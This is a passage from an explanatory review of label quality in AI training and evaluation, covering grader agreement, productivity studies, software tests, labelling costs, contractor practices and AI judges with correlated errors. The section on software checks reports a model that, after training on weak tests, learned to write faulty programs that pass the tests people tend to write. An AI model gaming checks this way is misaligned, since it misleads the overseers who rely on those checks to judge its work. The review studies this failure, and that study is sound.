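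Graders agreed more often when judging weaker models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that these models' work is easier to distinguish from a professional's, but chance also raises agreement when one side usually wins. GPT-4o beat the professional only 12.5% of the time. Ignoring ties, two graders who each picked GPT-4o at random 12.5% of the time would agree on 78% of comparisons.

Chance matters even more for the 94.4% agreement in the Remote Labor Index. The best agent in the original study completed only 2.5% of projects acceptably, and two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95.1% of the time. The 94.4% mostly shows that evaluators could recognise obvious failures, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video where the client wanted eight minutes. If an agent completed 40% of projects acceptably, chance agreement would be only 52%, so 94.4% agreement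 would be much more informative. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex.

### Does a concrete criterion help?

In the Remote Labor Index, evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether a client would accept the work and 56.9% of the time on which of two agents had done better. But the comparison between agents shows more agreement beyond chance, since random choices would produce agreement of only about 33%. Evaluators chose opposite agents only 5.9% of the time, and most of their other disagreements were about whether to call a tie. The higher raw agreement on acceptance is therefore weak evidence that experts agree more when the question is more specific.

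In HealthBench, the criterion explained 15.8% of the variation in whether physicians said an answer passed, but only about 4% to 7% of the variation in whether they disagreed with each other. Criteria that called for more of a value judgement produced slightly more disagreement.

Missing information mattered more. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a case left out relevant context or used ambiguous wording, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Physicians might well agree that the evidence for a treatment is mixed, but disagree about a dose if they don't know the patient's age. Supplying such details could therefore help more than rewriting the criterion, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

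Borgohain and Mariathas also found that physicians agreed on clearly good or bad answers and disagreed on borderline ones. This partly follows from their method, because they measured an answer's quality by how many physicians passed it. The pattern was weaker but still present when they left each physician's own verdict out of the calculation.

Specific criteria can work well, as they did when clinicians used a 30-item form to rate mental-health conversations. But when Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists for each freelance project, they found that work could satisfy the checklist and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. They switched to asking whether a reasonable client would accept the work.

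### Misjudging one's own results

People can misjudge an outcome even when they have lived through it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced software developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. For each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI tools.

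Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, but after the study the developers still estimated that it had reduced their time by 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a reduction of 39% and machine learning researchers predicted 38%.

The developers recorded the time for each task themselves, so losing track of time presumably doesn't explain their error. To judge how much time AI had saved, they also had to estimate how long the same task would have taken without it, which nobody had observed. Users face the same difficulty when a company asks whether a chatbot saved them time. Random assignment lets researchers estimate the average effect, but it can't provide a correct label for a single task.

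The slowdown applies to tools from the first half of 2025. METR (2026) ran a larger study from August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time among developers from the original trial and 4% less among new recruits. Both estimates were within the margin of error of no change.

METR considers even these results unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks for the same reason. This probably removed many of the cases where AI helped most. METR thinks AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but can't say by how much.

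People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median speedup of three times from AI tools, and said the tools had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. Their answers were fairly consistent with one another but may still be inaccurate. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew how wrong such estimates had been before.

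### Outcomes that software can check

For some tasks, a program can check the outcome without a human judge. For example, it can run a set of tests on a piece of software, and running them again usually gives the same result. These pass-or-fail labels are cheap and highly reliable, but their validity depends on what the tests cover.

Faulty programs can pass when the tests are too easy, as the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues shows. After training on two simple tests, the model wrote faulty programs that passed all of the three to five tests each evaluator devised. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, so it would have had about a 2% chance of passing three tests picked at random from that set. Training seems to have taught the model to pass the sort of test that people tend to write.

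A faulty program is less likely to pass when there are more tests. Suppose it fails one test in five, and the test results are independent. It has a 64% chance of passing two tests but only a 0.05% chance of passing 34, the average number for these puzzles. When the researchers rewarded the model only for passing every test, its programs became more correct.

Even a complete set of tests leaves out things people care about, such as how easy a program is to maintain. The model trained on two tests also wrote more tangled, harder-to-read programs, and nothing in its reward discouraged this. Some developers in METR's later study said that the quality of their code and the amount of documentation differed when they used AI.

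Other kinds of work have the same problem. Some of the web games that the AI agents built for freelance projects worked but looked unprofessional. In GDPval, professionals rated Claude Opus 4.1's work highest overall, and it stood out for formatting and slide layout. GPT-5 stood out for accuracy, including correct calculations, so a program that checked only the calculations might well have ranked it first.

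## What do reliable labels cost, and can more annotators or better filtering repair weak ones?

Automated tests cost almost nothing to rerun, but most evidence about preferences still comes from people, who need to be paid and often disagree. Developers try to improve weak labels by adding annotators, writing more precise instructions, giving more weight to the people who seem most reliable, or using AI models as labellers. These methods can make labels much more consistent, but they do little to correct errors that most labellers share.

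### What a label costs

Published prices for the same kind of label differ more than tenfold. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which used fewer than 20 trained annotators, estimates $0.10 to $0.70 for each comparison of two answers, which takes ten seconds to five minutes. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) calculates $1.30 to $1.55 per item from the $60,000 or more paid to crowdworkers for a 2022 dataset. Simpler labels can cost less. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), online workers paid £9 an hour labelled TikTok comments for hate speech at 8.3 cents each. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), three people's labels for one text cost £0.41 in total.

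Labels that need more skill tend to take longer. Annotators for *MRMR* (2025) worked on academic questions in their own subject for a base rate of $7 an hour. Each question took ten minutes, plus four to check, or about $1.60 in total. *OpenCUA* (2025) paid about $20,000 for recordings of people doing 22,000 computer tasks, or 91 cents each, at roughly ten tasks an hour. Neither project paid professional rates. The professionals in GDPval spent over an hour on each comparison, so at $60 an hour each label would cost more than $60.

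Asking annotators to explain their judgements also takes more time. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a judgement took just under a minute, and logging how people used the interface added no time. Having them go back over their reasoning aloud added about five minutes. Those explanations were the most useful data for simulating each person's judgements, and the interface logs were the least useful.

Delays vary as much as prices. The crowdworkers in the sentiment study finished within two days, while students took several weeks. Lambert says a fairly small contract for chatbot comparisons costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. Developers have to book mathematics or coding annotators weeks ahead, and they often discard much of the early data. If they discard a third of the labels, each remaining one costs 50% more. Delay also makes labels less useful, because comparisons work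 best when the answers come from the model the developer is currently training.

Other signals have quite different costs:

| Signal | Cost of a label | Typical wait | Amount of data | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks, scrolling and replies | Almost nothing | None | Nearly every user | The company records what people do and write |
| Gaze and facial expressions | Equipment, plus up to two hours per minute of video for hand-coded faces | Seconds to days | Usually tens or hundreds of people | A camera films the person |
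| Thumbs and hearts | Almost nothing | Seconds | Fewer than one answer in 100 | Little beyond the conversation itself |
| Wellbeing surveys | Payments to participants | Weeks | Hundreds or thousands of people | Questions about mood and loneliness |
| Outcome judgements | From a fraction of a cent for a software test to over an hour of a professional's time | Seconds to months | Depends on who checks the result | May require details of what the user did next |
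| Paid comparisons | About $0.10 to $1.55 | Weeks | Tens of thousands of pairs | Little with invented questions, much more with real conversations |

### The people who read the conversations

Real conversations show what users ask for, but somebody has to read them to label them. *Inside 'Project Lily'*, a 404 Media investigation (Cox, 2026), describes how OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to rate answers to real ChatGPT prompts. A contractor reads the prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and criticises several possible answers. The label is therefore still an outsider's judgement, even though the contractor has seen private material.

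The contractors don't see usernames, but some tasks include a summary of the user's past chatbot use, occasionally with clues about where the user lives. OpenAI runs conversations through software that removes personal information, but it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Some of the users had asked ChatGPT to keep the content to itself, so they presumably didn't expect anyone to read it. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review.

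Removing more detail would protect users better but could make the labels worse. In HealthBench, physicians were much more likely to disagree about an answer when relevant context was missing.

A second investigation by the same reporter, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), found that some OpenAI projects involve more than ten thousand contractors, and that several people had been fired for using AI to do the work. Contractors who check other people's work look for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording and unusual speed. They are told not to use AI-detection tools because the tools are unreliable. One dismissed contractor called the work joyless. Another person, who has worked for several AI companies, reported either choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

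A few anonymous interviews can't show how common this is, but we can work out how each behaviour would affect the labels. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer answer A, but 5% of the workforce deliberately choose the answer they think is worse. A's share of the labels falls only from 80% to 77% (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2). Contractors who paste the answers into a chatbot could do more damage, although their labels may look better. If they use the same chatbot, they will tend to agree with each other and will all pass on its biases.

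### Averaging several annotators

The usual remedy for random error is to average several people's scores. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much this helps:

ρ_k = kρ₁ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ₁),

where ρ₁ is the reliability of one rater, usually estimated as the correlation between two raters' scores, and ρ_k is the reliability of an average over k raters. If ρ₁ is 0.40, three raters give 1.2/1.8, or 0.67, and five give 2.0/2.6, or 0.77. Doubling the number again to ten raises reliability only to 0.87.

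The formula also gives the number of raters a project needs. For a target reliability of 0.75, it becomes k = 3(1 − ρ₁)/ρ₁, rounded up. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of drawings by AI models, uses this version. In earlier data on drawings, two people's creativity ratings correlated at 0.39, so an average of eight ratings had a reliability of 0.84. A pilot for *PainterBench* left ρ₁ uncertain for its own drawings, so the researchers chose 12 raters, which would be enough even at the low end of the estimate.

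Psychiatrists rated chatbot answers with intraclass correlations of 0.09 to 0.30, so reaching the same target would take 7 to 31 psychiatrists per answer. Their average rating would still mix different ideas of good care.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) notes that the formula assumes the extra raters are interchangeable with the existing ones. The paper therefore treats its own projection for five AI judges as an upper bound. A more basic limitation is that the formula counts anything the raters share, including a bias, as a real difference between the items.

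For example, suppose that quality accounts for 20% of the variation in annotators' scores, a shared preference for length accounts for another 20%, and each annotator's random error accounts for the remaining 60%. Suppose also that quality and length are unrelated. Two annotators' scores then correlate at 0.40, as before. Averaging five annotators' scores raises reliability to 0.77, and averaging an unlimited number would raise it to 1. But the correlation between the scores and quality rises only from 0.45 with one annotator to 0.62 with five, and cannot exceed 0.71 however many annotators are added.

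### New items or repeat labels?

A developer with money for 1,000 labels could label 1,000 items once or 200 items five times. For estimating an average, such as how highly people rate a chatbot overall, new items are usually the better purchase. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.40, the variance of the error in the average is proportional to

(0.4k + 0.6) / B,

where B is the total number of labels and k is the number per item. Five labels per item make this 2.6 times as large as one label per item. So 1,000 items labelled once are as informative as 520 items labelled five times, which takes 2,600 labels.

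Experiments broadly support spreading labels across more items rather than collecting more labels per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested how well a few of a panel's labels predict the rest. In three sets of emotion labels, the first additional label on an item improved predictions roughly three times as much as the second. In all 15 simulated comparisons, spreading a fixed budget across items also worked better than concentrating it on fewer items, and the difference was statistically significant in 14 of them.

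Repeat labels become more valuable when individual labels are very unreliable. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) trained software to recognise handwritten digits after deliberately corrupting some of the labels. As they corrupted more labels, relabelling old examples became more important compared with adding new ones, because too many wrong labels damaged the software's performance.

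More raters per item also matter when the developer needs to know how opinions on each item divide. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed total number of responses, collecting as many as 100 per item could make comparisons between two AI models more reproducible. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that researchers underestimate how many raters they need if they ignore each person's habits. Accounting for those habits raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 in one dataset and from 9 to 20 in another. If one unusually strict person rates every item, averaging out that strictness takes more raters rather than more items.

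For training data, a sensible default is to spend most of the labelling budget on new items and relabel a random sample to measure reliability. For a small test set used to choose between models, extra raters per item may be worth the money.

### Asking for opinions or applying a rule

Better instructions can raise agreement without extra annotators. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive instructions, under which annotators give their own views, from prescriptive ones, under which they apply a rule that somebody else has written.

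The researchers randomly assigned 60 people to three groups, which labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition didn't help, presumably because people filled the gaps with their own views. The detailed guidelines worked very well, but that shows only that people can apply the same rule. Guidelines that classified every insult as hateful might produce just as much agreement.

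Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell a cautionary example in which UCLA researchers worked hard to get high agreement on categories of television violence. The coders agreed, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would do.

Prescriptive instructions are still right for some purposes. A company enforcing a content policy needs labels that follow it, and Röttger and colleagues note that written guidelines let outsiders see and challenge the rules. But if the aim is to learn what users prefer, a rule replaces the users' preferences with those of whoever wrote it. Labels are harder to interpret when the instructions mix the two approaches. One of OpenAI's guides for contractors asks for answers that are "appropriately warm", which leaves each contractor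 to decide how warm that is. Unless the rest of the guidance settles the question, the labels will partly reflect company policy and partly the contractors' tastes.

Whether disagreement between annotators is a fault depends on the question. Kraus and Kroll give the example of counting how often the name Susan appears in a document. This has one right answer, so any disagreement is an error. But people who disagree about whether a remark is sexist may have different beliefs, and discarding their disagreement would lose that information. Some of it will still come from tiredness or misreading, which repeating questions can help identify.

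### Weighting the more reliable annotators

Another approach is to work out who labels well and rely more on them. The difficulty is that there are no right answers to mark people against. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use a method that builds on work by Dawid and Skene from 1979. It alternates between two steps:

1. Estimate the true preference for each pair of answers, giving more weight to annotators with better records.
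2. Update each annotator's record by comparing their labels with those estimates.

The method repeats these steps until the estimates settle. Suppose one annotator with an estimated accuracy of 90% prefers answer A, while two with estimated accuracies of 60% prefer B. If ties are impossible and both answers start with equal chances of being better, the evidence for A is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and for B it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The method therefore gives A an 80% probability of being better, even though the majority voted for B.

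It then drops pairs it classes as ties and weights the rest in training by how much reliable annotators agree. The weights don't differ much. In the version with the best overall results, a unanimous pair gets 0.88 and an evenly split one still gets 0.50.

Huang and colleagues tested this with several training methods, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. The table shows how often a small model, Llama 3 8B, beat a reference model on two benchmarks after training on MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators.

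| Training | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 30.3% | 36.9% |
| Ordinary DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO without the labels annotators were least confident about | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| DPO with agreement weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| DPO with reliability estimates only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| DPO with both | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the benefit comes from estimating reliability rather than from the agreement weights. The full method improved 32 of 36 scores across both datasets, both models and all three training methods, 15 of them significantly, and slightly lowered the other four. Some of this gain may come simply from dropping contested pairs, since the method classified 29% of MultiPref as ties, compared with 12% under ordinary averaging.

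The largest gains came with SimPO, a training method that did very badly on the second dataset, from HelpSteer2. The new method raised Llama's unadjusted score there from 12.3% to 25.6%, still below the 31.6% the model scored before any preference training. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated all labels in the same position as one person's. AI models judge both benchmarks, so the results don't show directly that people would prefer the new answers.

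The more serious concern is that the method judges reliability by assuming each pair has one true preference. Its results depend on that assumption, just as the results of the Twitter method that used one button to interpret other behaviour depended on its own starting assumption. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer brisk answers, 30% prefer warm ones, and everyone is perfectly consistent. The method will probably conclude that the brisk answers are better and that the 30% are unreliable. If an annotator in that minority disagrees with the consensus nine times in ten, the method will even count their vote for a warm answer as evidence for the brisk one.

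Huang and colleagues say the estimated preference isn't meant to impose a single correct answer, but training still treats one answer in each pair as the winner. Simpler filters can also change whose views count. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent raters, some majority verdicts on harm flipped. Röttger and colleagues warn that even ordinary majority voting can discard minority beliefs. They cite evidence that annotators who aren't Black are more likely to label African American English as toxic, so a mostly non-Black panel could outvote the people who know the dialect best.

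Developers can preserve such differences by modelling annotators or groups separately, or by training on the share of people who chose each label. This requires much more data. Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing a population's views on one item takes dozens or hundreds of annotators. One study they cite had 641 annotators but covered only 15 examples.

### AI labellers

Labels from AI models usually cost much less than labels from people. Banerjee and colleagues spent one to two cents per comparison, including the cost of generating the conversation and both answers. In the TikTok study, GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. But the largest models can cost far more. The sentiment study estimated 36 cents per example for GPT-5.2 Pro, close to the price of three crowdworkers.

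Banerjee and colleagues trained three small models on human or AI-generated comparisons bought with the same budget, and had an AI judge score the results. AI data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars. At $1,000, the human data covered only 769 pairs and helped little. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models became more helpful than with the best AI data, but none became better at summarising. Splitting the budget between the two sources generally did worse than spending it all on the better one.

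The human data might have done better if the comparisons had been cheaper. At Skywork's lowest figure, 10,000 comparisons would cost $1,000 instead of $13,000. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the models first learned to imitate the preferred answers in each dataset. The AI data may have done better partly because it contained better answers. The AI judge might also have favoured the style that AI labellers reward, although it agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other.

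AI labellers repeat their verdicts very consistently, but this can hide a bias towards answers in a particular position. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ran AI judges several times and also swapped the order of the answers. Qwen 3 8B had the highest retest reliability on one benchmark, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.99, yet swapping the answers changed 19% of its verdicts there and 37% on a second benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost as repeatable, but swapping changed only 3.5% and 2% of its verdicts on the same two benchmarks. Judging every pair in both orders can remove this particular bias.

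AI models also tend to agree with one another more than people do. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), models agreed more than people on nine of ten questions about hateful comments. On whether a comment was hate speech, alpha was 0.86 for the models and 0.66 for people. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) found an average weighted kappa of 0.71 among three AI graders of law essays and 0.47 among three human examiners. But two of the human examiners had a kappa of 0.75 with each other, and the human and AI panels were about equally consistent when three contested answers to one question were excluded.

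High agreement is useful only if the judges don't make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli found an r of 0.391, so nine judges were worth only 9/4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Human panels were worth 4.0 to 5.8. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Methods that gave more weight to better judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges, even when they could use the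 correct answers.

This formula has the same denominator as the Spearman–Brown formula. An average is more reliable when the scores are correlated but less informative when the errors are correlated. We can't tell from the agreement rate alone which kind of correlation caused the agreement.

Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are still correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 comparisons with trusted labels. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. On 300 comparisons about safety, accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60. Adding weaker models made the panel's errors more independent. The best mixed panel was slightly more accurate than the three strong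 models on safety, but less accurate on the general comparisons.

Some of these shared errors could be mistakes in the trusted labels. If 5% of those labels were wrong, and each judge independently made mistakes on 3% of items, the judges would appear 92% accurate, with an error correlation of about 0.59. That could explain the result for the general comparisons, but it is less plausible for safety, where far more labels would have to be wrong.

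Hossain and colleagues recommend testing AI judges on a small set of trusted examples before combining their votes. This is straightforward for facts, but for matters of taste the trusted examples would have to come from the people whose preferences the system is supposed to learn.
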